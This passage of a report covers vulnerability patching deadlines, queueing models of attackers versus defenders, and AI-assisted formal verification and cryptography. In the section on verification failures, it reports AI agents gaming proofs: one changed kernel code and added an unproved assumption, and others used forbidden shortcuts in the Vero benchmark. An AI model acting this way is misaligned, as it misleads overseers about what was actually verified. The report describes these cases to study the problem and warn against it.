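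The strictest deadline is three days. Less urgent flaws get two weeks or two months, and the least urgent can wait for the next system upgrade. At one large agency, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*. Summaries of the order differ on what puts a flaw in the three-day group. Paubox lists all four conditions. Tenable, a security company, goes through the order's table of 16 combinations and says a flaw qualifies if it is on the exploited list and gives total control. If Tenable is right, the three-day rule also covers systems that outsiders can't reach directly.

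To patch 95% of its machines within the demanding three-day limit, an agency needs a half-life of about 17 hours. Patching within three days would have avoided the PaperCut campaign, but it doesn't protect against an attack in the first nine hours. The strictest group contains only flaws that attackers have already used, so its deadline doesn't protect the first victims.

A patch closes the way in but doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so agencies must in some cases check whether anyone got in before it was installed.

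The order doesn't bind private companies, hospitals or state governments, and it excludes national security systems such as the NSA's classified network. But FedRAMP (2026), the US program that certifies cloud services for federal use, made matching rules mandatory for its suppliers from the same date, about six months earlier than planned. Suppliers that don't follow them after March 7, 2027, will lose their certification. These suppliers often serve other customers from the same systems, so the federal deadline may speed up repairs for those customers too.

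The three-day limit assumes that a patch or another remedy already exists, as the law firm Wiley observes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. The cloud rules allow for the lack of a patch by letting a supplier change a system so that outsiders can't reach the flaw or can't automate the attack. The supplier may then not need to repair the flaw fully.

### Protecting systems without a patch

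Isolation is usually the first thing to try. Suppose a hospital has a scanner that runs an old operating system and shares a network with 5,000 office computers. Someone who takes over any of those computers can attack the scanner. If the hospital moves the scanner to a separate network and lets it exchange data only with the image archive, the attacker has to take over the archive first. This would have mattered with WannaCry, which spread from one machine to others on the same network. Sanabria applied the same logic to PHP, advising people to patch public websites first and treat old devices as low risk as long as untrusted networks can't reach them.

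Isolation works before anyone knows about a particular flaw, and attackers can't undo it by writing exploits faster. It fails when people make exceptions. For example, someone opens a connection so a supplier can repair a hospital scanner remotely, and it is still open three years later. Automation can help by regularly comparing existing connections with the ones the hospital approved.

Where people do need remote access, strong authentication can protect an old system. The hospital can put a gateway in front of the system that requires a password and a physical security key before letting anyone through. The old system's own login may be faulty, but an outsider can't reach it without getting past the gateway. The gateway itself has to be patched very quickly, but one modern gateway is much easier to keep current than forty old devices.

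Logging shortens the time an intruder has inside, which was 76 days at Equifax, but it doesn't keep anyone out. The records should go to a separate machine, so that someone who controls the old device can't erase them. A scanner is easy to monitor because it does the same few things every day. If it suddenly contacts a server abroad, a simple rule can raise the alarm and cut the connection. An office computer that contacts hundreds of sites a day is much harder to monitor.

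Replacement is the only one of the four that removes the flaw, and it is the slowest and most expensive. A model can help write a new version of an old program, but somebody still has to buy a new scanner, install it and train people to use it. Hospitals and factories can reduce the problem by checking, before they buy equipment, how quickly the supplier has released patches in the past and how long it promises to keep releasing them. If a scanner will last 15 years and its maker promises seven years of updates, the hospital should plan for eight years without patches or budget for an earlier replacement.

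## Calculating what happens when both sides speed up

The stages in a flaw's life affect one another. Faster discovery gives the repair team more work, so patches take longer and attackers have more time. Researchers can calculate the combined effect by treating open flaws as a queue, in which flaws arrive, wait for repair and leave.

Suppose a team can repair ten flaws a week. If eight arrive each week at random times, a flaw takes half a week on average from arrival to repair. With nine arrivals it takes one week, and with 9.9 it takes ten weeks. In the simplest kind of queue, the average time is 1 / (capacity − arrivals), so delays grow quickly as arrivals approach capacity. At ten arrivals or more, the backlog grows without end.

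### A race between the patch and the exploit

Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, add attackers to the queueing model. An open flaw leaves the queue when someone patches or exploits it, whichever comes first. The more flaws are open, the faster exploits occur.

They then multiply the rates by four to represent AI. The last column of the table adds a check on their results.

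| Case | Flaws arriving | Patching capacity | Exploits, as published | Fewest exploits that keep the queue steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 2.5 |
| Arrivals, attack and defense all four times faster | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 10 |
| Arrivals and attack four times faster, defense unchanged | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 17.5 |

The published numbers are too low for a queue with a stable length. If five flaws arrive and the team patches at most 2.5, attackers must remove at least the other 2.5 for the queue to stay stable. The comparison between the first two rows still holds, because multiplying every rate by four runs the same process four times as fast. Attackers exploit the same share of flaws and four times as many per week. Yun and colleagues describe this increase as faster than proportional, but in their example it is exactly proportional. The increase is worse than proportional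 only in the one-sided case.

Whether four times as many exploits per week means four times the harm depends on the supply of flaws. If the supply is fixed, attackers carry out the same exploits sooner and then run out. If programmers using AI write flawed code four times as fast, the higher rate continues.

Yun and colleagues fitted the repair side of the model to 4,410 flaws that Google's automatic testing service OSS-Fuzz found in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. The fitted queue reproduces the number of open flaws almost as well as resampling the real records does, but it needed different settings for each of ten periods. The data contain no attacks, so the fit does not test the model of the race between attackers and defenders.

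Yun and colleagues found that repair times have a long tail. If flaws had a constant half-life of 30 days, a quarter would still be open after 60 days and one in 256 after 240. In a long-tailed distribution like theirs, each doubling of an already long delay cuts the number of open flaws by a factor of only about two to four. Very old flaws are therefore far more common than you would expect from the average repair time.

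### When attackers attract more attackers

A real flaw can be exploited more than once. Somebody may publish working code, others copy it, and the number of attackers grows until the patch arrives. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this growth. The paper doesn't specify a unit of time, so the table uses months.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their example |
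|---|---|---|
| γ | New flaws per month | 0.8 |
| δ | Rate at which defenders discover each hidden flaw | 0.25, or four months on average |
| μ | Flaws the team can patch per month | 1 |
| λ | New attackers that each active attacker attracts per month | 0.4 |
| λ₀ | Attackers per month who come to each flaw independently | 0.4 |
| θ | Rate at which each active attacker exploits the flaw and leaves | 0.25 |

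The number of attackers grows at rate λ − θ, since each one attracts others at rate λ and leaves at rate θ. Repair proceeds at rate μ − γ, because new flaws use up part of the team's capacity. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if both δ and μ − γ are greater than λ − θ. This means the number of attackers must take longer to double than it takes for half the flaws to get through discovery, and longer than it takes for half to get through repair.

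If κ = λ − θ and *r* = μ − γ, their formula for the expected number of exploits can be rearranged as

θλ₀ × [*r*² + *r*δ + δ² − κ(*r* + δ)] / [*r*δ(*r* − κ)(δ − κ)]

In the example, κ is 0.15 and *r* is 0.20, so the result is 0.1 × 0.085 / 0.00025 = 34 exploits per flaw. As κ approaches *r* or δ, the denominator approaches zero and the result grows without limit.

Cosandal and colleagues then double λ, λ₀, δ and μ, and leave γ and θ unchanged. Patching now has ample spare capacity, but discovery is too slow because λ − θ has risen to 0.55 and δ only to 0.50, so the expectation is infinite. The table also includes cases that they did not calculate.

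| What changes | λ − θ | δ | μ − γ | Exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Attack and defense 1.2 times as fast | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 18 |
| Attack and defense 1.5 times as fast | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.70 | 34 |
| Attack and defense twice as fast | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Infinite |
| Attack twice as fast, defense three times | 0.55 | 0.75 | 2.20 | 2 |
| Every rate doubled, including γ and θ | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

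A small equal speed-up helps defenders here because it relieves an overloaded repair team, but a larger one hurts them because discovery can't keep up. To keep the expectation finite, defenders have to become more than 2.2 times as fast when attackers become twice as fast, and more than 15 times as fast when attackers become ten times as fast.

When every rate doubles, the number of exploits per flaw stays at 34, but twice as many flaws appear. The total rises from about 27 exploits a month to 54, which is the same effect as in the model by Yun and colleagues.

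The infinite result depends heavily on leaving θ unchanged. The number of new attackers doubles, but each still takes as long to exploit the flaw and leave, so λ − θ grows almost fourfold. If θ doubles too and only γ stays the same, the expected number of exploits falls from 34 to about 7. Cosandal and colleagues note that a higher exploit rate can reduce the total because attackers leave sooner. This reduction is doubtful in practice, since a criminal who has finished with one victim may well use the same flaw on the next.

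How defenders divide their effort also matters. Cosandal and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total of μ + δ, the best division makes δ equal to μ − γ. After both sides double, the total is 2.5, and setting δ to 0.85 and μ to 1.65 would give about 4 exploits per flaw instead of an infinite number. This assumes that a company can trade patching speed for discovery speed one for one, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Still, it would be a mistake to use every gain from automation for faster patching while flaws stay hidden for months.

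### What an infinite average means

Cosandal and colleagues explain that the average number of exploits per flaw diverges, even though every flaw has a finite number, because a few flaws stay open for an unusually long time while their attackers keep multiplying. In the doubled case, among long-lasting flaws, the share still open falls by about 39% with each extra month, but the number of exploits per open flaw grows by about 73%. Flaws that last longer therefore add more to the average, despite being rarer.

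The next table uses the same formulas to compare flaws of different lifespans. It gives the average number of exploits against a flaw by the end of each lifespan.

| Share of flaws that last longer | Age before the speed-up | Exploits | Age after both sides double | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 7.5 months | 4 | 2.3 months | 0.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 30 months | 380 | 10 months | 185 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 54 months | 14,000 | 19 months | 30,000 |

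After the speed-up, a typical flaw does less harm than before, and only about the worst one in 1,000 does more, even though the average harm per flaw has risen from 34 to infinity.

The infinite average also requires an unlimited supply of attackers and victims. The PaperCut attacker compromised at least 440 systems, and no program has infinitely many installations. Suppose attacks on a flaw stop after 1,000 exploits because no vulnerable systems are left. If each flaw attracts exploits at the average pace for its age, the expected number is about 24 before the speed-up and 10 after it. The speed-up increases the expected number only if the limit is more than a million. The example therefore shows that equal acceleration can make the rarest cases much worse, which matters most for programs with millions of users, but it doesn't show that equal acceleration would harm most software.

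Attackers may also lose interest. In a second version of the model, the rate at which each attacker attracts others fades over time, so the expected number of exploits always stays finite. With λ at 0.5 and the rate fading by about 10% per unit of time, the expected number can't exceed 148.

Long-tailed repair times have the opposite effect. Cosandal and colleagues assume that very long delays become rare at a steady exponential rate. With the long tail that Yun and colleagues found, the average would be infinite whenever λ is even slightly greater than θ, however fast the typical repair is. An assessor should therefore set a realistic limit on the number of victims, so that the numbers being compared are finite, and treat the threshold as a warning about old flaws.

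### More than one repair queue

In both models, the defender has one pool of repair capacity, so any free worker can take the next flaw. Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, tested this assumption on public records of software issues, most of which may not be security flaws. In the Apache and Mozilla samples, between 94% and 100% of issues joined queues where work arrived at least as fast as people finished it.

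Stucke then estimated what share of its critical issues each project could handle if it reserved a quarter of its capacity for them. For Qt, which makes tools for building applications, the share was 12.8% if every project worked alone and 98.1% if projects with shared expertise helped one another. For the database maker MariaDB, it was 14.2% either way, because the colleagues who could help were also overloaded. Two organizations with the same total capacity can therefore have very different delays, and a single value of μ doesn't capture that difference.

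Delays also grow sharply as staff approach full capacity. For Apache, Stucke estimated that a critical issue would take 640 days on average if the people reserved for such work were busy 90% of the time, 137.5 days at 70%, and 46.7 days at 50%. Nobody has tried the policy, and the estimates assume one shared pool. Half of Apache's critical issues took 17 days or less, so a few very old issues account for much of the average.

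A steady-state formula also leaves out the surge in discovered flaws when a better model first arrives. In the long run, flaws can't reach the repair team faster than programmers create them, but defenders may first have to work through flaws that built up over decades. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models this with a pool of hidden flaws that new code refills.

Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden flaws and gains ten a month. Searchers find 1% of the hidden flaws each month, and the maintainer can patch 12 a month, so the maintainer keeps up. A new model then raises the share found to 10%. Searchers find about 100 flaws in the first month, the backlog of known, unpatched flaws peaks at about 800 after three years, and the maintainer needs more than 37 years to clear it. If automation also doubles patching to 24 a month, the backlog peaks at about 500 and clears in just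 over five years. In both cases, the maintainer can patch more flaws each month than the program gains, so the long-run condition is met from the first day.

The best real-world evidence on this surge comes from the companies in Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 of them with Chinese firms that could not use Anthropic's model. The Glasswing companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms. They didn't become slower at fixing flaws reported by one large outside program, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Attackers exploited a smaller share of the disclosed flaws within a month, but the number they exploited did not change.

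This is evidence against the idea that finding more flaws must immediately create a repair backlog, at least in some of the world's richest software companies. But Mosk could observe only flaws that a company had fixed and disclosed. There were about 470 extra disclosures a month, while the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, so a backlog could be growing among undisclosed flaws. These companies also had a better model than most attackers, so their results are weak evidence of what happens when both sides share one.

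### Adding installation

Both models treat a flaw as harmless once its patch is complete, so they leave out the hospital that needs 60 days to install it. An older model, described in CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, separates writing a patch from installing it. In that model, if attackers could write exploits instantly and defenders could write patches instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than without those abilities, because the patches would still have to be installed.

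The model by Cosandal and colleagues can be extended with a third stage, installation, which must also be faster than λ − θ to keep the average finite. If half the remaining systems install the patch every 2.3 months and the limit stays at 1,000 exploits per flaw, the expected number of exploits in the original example rises from about 24 to 48.

In the best case from the earlier table, attack becomes twice as fast and discovery and patching become three times as fast. If installation doesn't speed up, the expected number of exploits is about 72 instead of 2. Users are then worse off than before, even though defenders have improved more than attackers at everything automation does well. This calculation is still generous to defenders, because it leaves out the information that a published patch gives attackers and the systems that never receive a patch.

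### What an assessor should measure

Averages of published delays are not enough to use these models. An assessor needs rates for each stage, for one program or organization at a time:

| Quantity | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| New flaws per month (γ) | How often the software changes, and how many flaws people later found in past releases |
| Discovery rate (δ) | The time between a flaw's introduction and its discovery, remembering that the hidden ones are missing from the data |
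| Repair capacity (μ) | Patches per month while a backlog exists, for each team that can't share its work |
| Installation | The time until half the systems have the patch, and the share that still lack it after a year |
| Attacker growth (λ − θ) | How quickly the number of separate attackers using a flaw doubles, as seen by decoy systems |
| Limit on exploits | The number of exposed installations |

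Faghani suggests similar sources for flaw creation and repair capacity. Attacker growth is the hardest to measure because decoys miss targeted attacks and one attacker can look like many.

Repair capacity is easier to estimate, but the estimates can still be far off. In *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026) estimated a logistics company's security staff and throughput using only the times when tickets opened and closed. Their staff estimates were within 8% of the company's own records in all three periods. Their throughput estimates were within about 2% in one period and 10% in another, but 39% too high during a 24-week transition.

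An error of that size can easily reverse the conclusion. For two of the earlier cases, the next table shows how much each rate would have to change, with the others held constant, to make the expected number of exploits infinite.

| Rate | Original example (34 exploits) | Attack doubled, defense tripled (2 exploits) |
|---|---|---|
| Repair capacity (μ) | 5% lower | 55% lower |
| New flaws (γ) | 6% higher | 206% higher |
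| Attraction of new attackers (λ) | 12.5% higher | 25% higher |
| Exploitation and departure (θ) | 20% lower | 80% lower |
| Discovery (δ) | 40% lower | 27% lower |

In the original example, 5% more repair capacity would reduce the expected number of exploits from 34 to 18, and 5% less would make the expected number infinite. An assessor who knows the capacity only to within 10% can't tell which side of the threshold the organization is on, and shouldn't report 34 as a forecast. In the second case, the same 10% error doesn't change which side the organization is on. The gap between attacker growth and the slowest defensive stage is therefore more informative than the expected number of exploits. An organization close to the threshold should add capacity at that stage before spending more on refining the estimate.

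## Replacing the search for flaws with proof

The queueing models assume that flaws keep arriving and that defenders have to find each one. Formal verification removes whole classes of flaws without a search. It is a machine-checked proof that, for every possible input, a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. If the proof rules out a kind of flaw, an attacker won't find one by spending more on searching or using a stronger model.

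### Testing a routine and proving it

Suppose a routine copies *n* bytes from a message into a buffer, a reserved area of memory that holds *m* bytes. The copy is safe if *n* never exceeds *m*. If both are 32-bit numbers, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs, and a computer that tests a billion pairs a second would need 585 years to try them all.

A proof needs only two cases. The routine compares *n* with *m* before it copies anything. If *n* is larger, the routine rejects the message. Otherwise *n* is at most *m*, and the copy fits. These cases cover every pair of values, and a computer can check the proof almost instantly.

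Suppose each message also has an eight-byte header, so the programmer has the routine check that *n* + 8 is at most *m*. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers wrap around to zero after 4,294,967,295. If a sender states a length of 4,294,967,290, the sum comes out as 2, the check passes, and the routine tries to copy four billion bytes. With a buffer of 4,096 bytes, only eight values of *n* cause this, so a million random tests have a 0.2% chance of hitting one. A good tester would try very large numbers early and might well catch it. An attempted proof would catch it without relying on luck, because the step from "*n* + 8 is at most *m*" to "*n* is at most *m*" fails in 32-bit arithmetic.

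But suppose the person who set up the proof had described *n* as an ordinary whole number that never wraps around. The proof would then succeed, and its reasoning would be correct, but the flaw would remain because *n* can wrap around on the real machine.

Finding a proof can take months, but checking one is mechanical. A defender with a proof checker can therefore use unreliable tools to search for proofs, since the checker rejects bad ones and a failed attempt uses only computing time. This weakens the advantage attackers get from being able to tolerate unreliable tools. However, attackers can run the same tools on unverified software, and the step where a proof fails often points to a flaw.

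### From safer languages to full proof

Full verification is the most demanding of several kinds of guarantee.

| Guarantee | What it rules out | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe language | Reading or writing outside the proper area of memory | Write the program in that language |
| Automated check of one property | Violations of that property | State the property; a solver does the rest |
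| Full verification | Any departure from the specification | Write the specification and obtain a proof |

In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the overflow in the copying routine can't happen in ordinary code. Either the compiler rejects the program or it stops running before it writes outside the buffer. Google has written much of Android's new code in Rust. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. The yearly number of these flaws had already dropped from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50, according to The Hacker News (2025).

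Google's engineers found one potential memory flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for the older languages C and C++. Because the Rust rate is based on only one flaw, the true rate could plausibly be five times higher, but that would still be about a thousand times lower than the figure for C and C++. A more serious problem is that the ratio probably overstates the difference, because people have had much longer to find flaws in the old code.

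Rust also lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe" when they need direct control of memory, for example to communicate with hardware. About 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. If those lines had flaws at the same rate as C, they would contain about 200. The one flaw Google found was a buffer overflow in an unsafe block of an image decoder, and Google fixed it before release. Android's memory allocator, which places inaccessible areas around large blocks of memory, would have stopped attackers from using it anyway.

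Memory safety covers only one class of mistake, so a Rust program can still send a patient's file to the wrong doctor. Android's November 2026 update fixed more than 200 flaws, including one that let an attacker run code without the user doing anything (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*).

Automated solvers can check some properties that a programming language doesn't enforce, such as whether a company's access rules could ever let a stranger read a certain folder. Amazon's cloud storage service runs a solver about a billion times a day as part of its access controls, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. Nobody has to write a proof, but the solver can handle only questions that can be expressed in a simple logical language.

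### What full verification used to cost

The best-known example of full verification is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof by 2009. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that each line of code required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day. At that rate, a million-line program would take more than 2,000 person-years. Kleppmann also estimates that perhaps a few hundred people worldwide can write such proofs.

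*A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) records 160 bugs in seL4's C code, of which testing found 16 and verification found the other 144. More testing would surely have found some of the 144, but it could not have shown that no bugs remained.

CompCert is a verified compiler that translates C into machine instructions. It took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). An unverified compiler can introduce flaws into a program whose source code is correct, so verifying the compiler protects every program built with it from such flaws.

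### How far AI has cut the cost

In 2026 AI agents made writing proofs much faster. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step. A mathematician had a five-year grant to do the same job, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In October the company Axiom Math finished formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the work took 24 days and 43.1 million lines, and uncovered 34 noteworthy problems in the published argument.

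The strongest result for software is the verification of xv6, a small operating system kernel that MIT uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified its 6,657 lines with AI agents in 102 days, as they report in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. If both researchers worked on nothing else, that is a little over half a person-year, or about one twenty-seventh of the labor per line that seL4 took.

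That ratio is only a rough guide because it leaves out the cost of running the agents, the two projects proved different things, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on tools that didn't exist in 2009. But xv6 was a hard case because it runs on eight processor cores that share memory. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) notes that earlier tests of automated proof mostly avoided both parallel work and shared memory. The MIT proof also covers the finished machine instructions, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

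People still did the design. The agents were good at finishing proofs once someone had organized the problem, but poor at choosing useful abstractions. Several times an agent spent days adding intermediate results without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers had to throw the work away and start again with a more precise request. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

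Smaller projects had similar results. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), an agent wrote about 6,000 lines of proof for one stage of a compiler in days, while a closely related proof had taken human experts months. The agent could adapt the experts' method, so the project tested its ability to imitate more than its ability to invent. Costs are also falling even when the model stays the same. *RAIN* (2026) describes a specialized proof agent that succeeded about as often as general coding agents and cost 17% to 49% less.

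In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a wider range of software. They translated 43 real projects into Lean and gave each agent 90 minutes to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. An incomplete proof can be worth much less than its percentage suggests, because the flaw may be in the unproved part.

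The failures were concentrated in certain projects. An average project had 63 specifications, so if each had an independent 87.3% chance of success, almost no project would have been completed. The hard ones depended on facts that had to hold across the whole program, and agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building a shared set of intermediate results. Ten projects were not completed by any agent. Stronger models have come out since, and 90 minutes is short compared with 102 days, so 27 is better treated as a minimum for current tools.

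### What doesn't carry over from mathematics

Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Anthropic could therefore have a program confirm that its agents had proved the statement in Lean's standard mathematical library, so nobody needed to read the proof's 13 million lines.

The theorem about xv6 is much longer. It describes what may appear on the screen when a user types certain commands, and its definitions take up about 4,600 lines. Another 21,000 lines describe the processor. The kernel has only 6,657 lines, so anyone who wants to know exactly what the theorem guarantees must read more lines than the kernel contains.

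Mathematicians had also already proved both of the big theorems on paper, so the agents could follow the published arguments. Most programs have no such argument, and the statement to be proved may be false because the program has flaws. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to fix ten flaws in the kernel and one in a search program before their proof could succeed. One flaw could leave a file's record stranded on the disk until the next restart if two programs deleted and created files at the same moment.

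Software also changes after someone has proved it correct. When only the code changed, as with each new version of xv6, agents repaired all the affected proofs within several hours. Changing the specification was the slowest part of the project, because strengthening the guarantee for one function could require new proofs in every part of the kernel that used that function.

### Where verified systems have failed

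Researchers have found flaws in several verified systems, and the location of each flaw is more informative than the number.

| System | What went wrong | Where the flaw was |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Wrong machine instructions in rare cases | Unverified parts, mostly the last step, which writes out the instructions |
| Amazon's C library | Checks that passed when they should have failed | The specifications |
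| xv6 | One core could restore access to memory that another had withdrawn | The official description of the processor |
| xv6 | A guarantee about crashes that didn't cover real crashes | The statement of the theorem |
| Lean | A "proof" of a contradiction | Compiled code that behaved differently from its logical definition |

None of these was an error in the reasoning of a checked proof. For CompCert, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) found no bugs in the verified parts, and far fewer bugs overall than in ordinary compilers. This is good evidence that proof works where it applies. An attacker with a model can also use this finding to focus the search outside the verified parts.

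Errors in specifications are the most worrying because the checker can't distinguish a wrong specification from a right one. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) examined a library that Amazon had checked with automated tools and found errors in the specifications, some of them several years old. In one case, the tool had replaced a function with a simplified stand-in to save time, and a mistake in the stand-in hid a mistake in the specification. Another report from the same study led Amazon to audit the library and related ones, and its engineers found many similar problems.

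A specification can also be vacuous, or true only because its conditions never occur. A checker will accept a proof that the copying routine is safe whenever *n* is both larger and smaller than *m*. The crash guarantee in xv6 had a related fault. It was meant to protect the files on the disk after a crash, but it assumed that the computer restarted with a brand-new disk. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished, and they then had to prove the real guarantee.

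Gaps in a specification can be easy to miss even when everything it states is true. Slides from Lean (2026) present an AI system that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The theorem covers only files that the library itself compressed, not the damaged or malicious files an attacker would send. A "compressor" that left every file unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, although it would fail the ordinary tests that the converted library passed.

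Models may also weaken the theorem to complete a proof. While working on xv6, one agent ran into a flaw that it didn't recognize, so it changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption. Of the specifications that the best agent in *Vero* failed to prove, the graders rejected 14% because the agent had used a forbidden shortcut. Anyone who relies on a proof should therefore have the checker list every assumption behind it.

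The Lean flaw shows why the list of assumptions is useful. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the security company Trail of Bits found that one text-handling function gave different answers in its compiled and logical forms. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how this let Lean accept a proof of anything, including a very short one of Fermat's theorem. But that proof relied on an extra assumption in Lean's list, that the compiler is correct. Anthropic's proof relies only on Lean's three standard assumptions. Lean's developers merged the first fix about three hours after the report and the last one five days later. Several teams have written independent checkers for Lean, and running a proof through two of them guards against a mistake in either one.

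One way to test a specification is to break the program on purpose. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) describes making small harmful changes to a program and confirming that each one causes the proof to fail. If someone deletes the length check from the copying routine and the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't cover overflows. A model can make thousands of such changes with little effort, so shared automation also helps with testing specifications.

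### Attacks that leave the theorem true

Every proof about software depends on things that people have to trust. *QED at Large* (2020) groups them into formal descriptions of parts such as the processor, parts that nobody has described formally, and the tools that check the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested their description of the computer against a software emulator, a simulated processor and a real circuit board. These tests make a serious mismatch between the description and the hardware less likely, but they can't cover every state of a real chip.

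An attacker can also do harm without violating the theorem. The xv6 proof doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets, so an attacker could extract a password by measuring how long an operation takes without contradicting the proof. It also doesn't guarantee that a program will ever finish.

Users can give up the protection that a proof provides. In xv6, a user can type a command that overwrites the program that reads commands. The kernel will still keep its own data intact, but the theorem no longer restricts what appears on the screen. Stolen passwords are a simpler case, because a verified login system admits anyone who gives the right password, as its specification requires. If criminals mostly get into a company through stolen passwords, verifying its kernel will hardly change the number of break-ins.

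The largest limit on proof is the amount of old code. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* puts Rust at about 0.2% of the Linux kernel, or just over 90,000 lines. The company has proved a first theorem about some of that Rust without changing it, but the other 99.8% of the kernel has no such protection. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* lists what is still missing: complete formal descriptions of the major programming languages, verified compilers that match the speed of ordinary ones, and reliable ways to translate old programs into safer languages.

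Even a finished replacement may go unused. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists this as one of three reasons why verification is rare, along with missing tools and high cost. AI helps with the tools and the cost, but it can't make the owner of an old system install the replacement. In *Vero*, agents sometimes made a proof easier by writing a simpler but slower program, which an owner could reasonably refuse to install.

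Android avoided much of this problem by using safer languages for new code without rewriting everything first. Its engineers also had practical reasons to switch, since they had to roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and reviews took about 25% less time.

### Which systems qualify

An assessor should look for a short specification that rarely changes, a small amount of code and hardware that the proof depends on but doesn't cover, and an owner who can replace the old version. The table applies these conditions to four invented cases.

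| System | Specification | What has to be trusted | Can the owner replace it? | Sensible goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image decoder in a phone | Short, if the goal is only that no file can corrupt memory | Little | Yes, by automatic update | Safer language now, full proof later |
| Kernel that keeps a new car's brakes separate from its radio | Short and stable | The processor and some devices | Yes, before the car goes on sale | Full proof |
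| Hospital billing program | Long, and it changes with the law | A database and many outside services | Yes | Safer language, and automated checks of who can see what |
| Twelve-year-old hospital scanner | Nobody has written one | Unknown | No | Isolation from the network |

How often the specification changes can determine whether a proof saves money. Suppose a software maker spends $200,000 a year finding and repairing flaws in one component. A proof would make that work unnecessary, but it would cost $600,000 initially and $50,000 a year to maintain. The maker would recover the initial cost in four years. If AI cut the initial cost to $60,000, the maker would recover it in about five months. But if the specification changed so often that maintaining the proof cost $200,000 a year, the maker would never recover the initial cost, however low it was.

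The assessor should also ask who wrote the specification. If one model wrote everything, the specification may contain the same mistake as the program, just as tests can share a patch's mistake, and the checker will accept the result. Someone who knows how people use the system should read the final theorem and say in plain words what an attacker could still do without violating it. This takes a minute for the copying routine, but for xv6 it means reading thousands of lines of definitions. There may be nobody who can do it for the billing program.

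## Judging fields where defenses take years: cryptography and biology

A software patch can take months to reach everyone who needs it, which cancels much of what defenders gain from faster research. In cryptography and biology, the equivalent of a patch can take years. Attacks in cryptography also require a mathematical discovery, and attacks in biology require materials and laboratory skill.

### Why faster computers don't threaten a good cipher

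Encryption takes its users almost no effort and is meant to be impossible to break. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An attacker who tests a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. If attackers' computers become 1,000 times faster, designers can restore the margin by adding ten bits to the key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys. When both sides simply get faster, the defender's advantage is clearer in encryption than anywhere else in software.

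Two strangers can agree on a secret key over an open network by relying on a mathematical problem that is easy to set and hard to solve. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number, and elliptic-curve systems rely on a different problem. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, and people trust them because decades of attempts to solve them quickly have failed. The danger is that someone finds a fast solution, which would weaken every product that uses the affected standard, even if its programmers made no mistakes. Errors in the code that implements a cipher are ordinary software flaws that machine-checked proof can rule out, but such a proof usually assumes that the underlying problem is hard.

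Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, though nobody has built one that large. NIST, the US standards agency, began a public competition for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

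### The lattice results of November 30, 2026

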